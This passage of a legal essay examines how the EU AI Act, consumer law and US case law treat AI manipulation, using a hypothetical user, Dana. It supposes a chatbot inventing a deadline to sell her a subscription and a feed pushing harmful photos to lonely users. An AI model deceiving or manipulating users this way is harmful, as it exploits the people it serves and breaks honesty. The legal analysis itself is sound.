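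A law based on effect alone could cover ordinary persuasion. An accurate vaccine leaflet or a good advertisement leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act avoids this problem by also requiring a particular kind of technique, an impaired decision and significant harm. The European Commission's view is that advertising is not manipulative in itself, and that a language course may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and consent.

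The requirement of harm greatly narrows the ban. One of the European Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. The ban doesn't apply because the likely result is temporary discomfort and better health, even though most definitions would call the chatbot's influence manipulative. The requirement protects harmless influence, but it also excludes most everyday manipulation from the ban.

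Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the ban is too narrow for chatbots that offer therapy. He accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but doubts it will prevent harm from months of conversations that each seem insignificant. The guidelines partly address this concern, because they recognise psychological harm that develops slowly and don't require it to have happened yet. But they still require a plausible link between the technique and the harm, which is hard to show when the user was already unhappy and no single reply stands out. Krook also argues that telling users they are talking to a machine won't prevent such harm, and may even increase their trust.

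Consumer law fills part of the gap. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm, and regulators need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a transaction. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, continuing to scroll through a feed counts as such a decision, so Dana's complaint may fit the directive better than the AI Act.

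The new ban on sexual images uses a different test. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if producing such images is the system's intended purpose, or if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The second condition doesn't require intent, and it doesn't punish a company for an isolated accident. A similar rule for manipulation would be attractive but harder to apply, because a reviewer can usually recognise a forbidden image by looking at it, but not a manipulative sentence.

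### What the maker still owes

When an AI system manipulates someone, comparing the system to an employee supports holding the company responsible, because employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Gervais and Nay use this model. They would treat a system's conduct as intentional in order to attribute it to the people behind it. They oppose making AI systems legal persons, because the systems can't be punished in any meaningful way and might attract blame that belongs to their makers.

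American courts have started to treat some algorithmic choices as the company's own. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeal court held that TikTok's algorithm was engaging in the company's own expressive activity when it recommended videos of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" to a child. A law that protects platforms from liability for other people's posts therefore did not protect TikTok for making those recommendations. On that reasoning, Dana's company could not defend itself by saying that her friends had taken the photographs and the software had only passed them on.

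Even if the company is responsible anyway, attributing intent to the system matters where a legal claim requires an intentional act. Suppose a chatbot sells Dana a subscription by inventing a deadline. A salesman who did this would have lied, and his employer would be liable for the lie. If only people can lie, nobody has lied to Dana, and a claim for deceit may fail even though she lost the same money. Treating the chatbot's false statement as a lie for this purpose would remove that obstacle, much as revising the concept of manipulation would let her complain about her feed without first finding a manipulator.

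Under the AI Act, the European Commission expects providers not to release systems that are reasonably likely to manipulate people in prohibited ways, and to build in safeguards against behaviour they can foresee. Deployers must not bypass those safeguards. A provider is not responsible for harm caused by events in a user's life that it couldn't have known about. But if Dana's company tested the feed, found that party photographs kept lonely people awake and left them in, it could not defend itself by saying that the algorithm had selected them.
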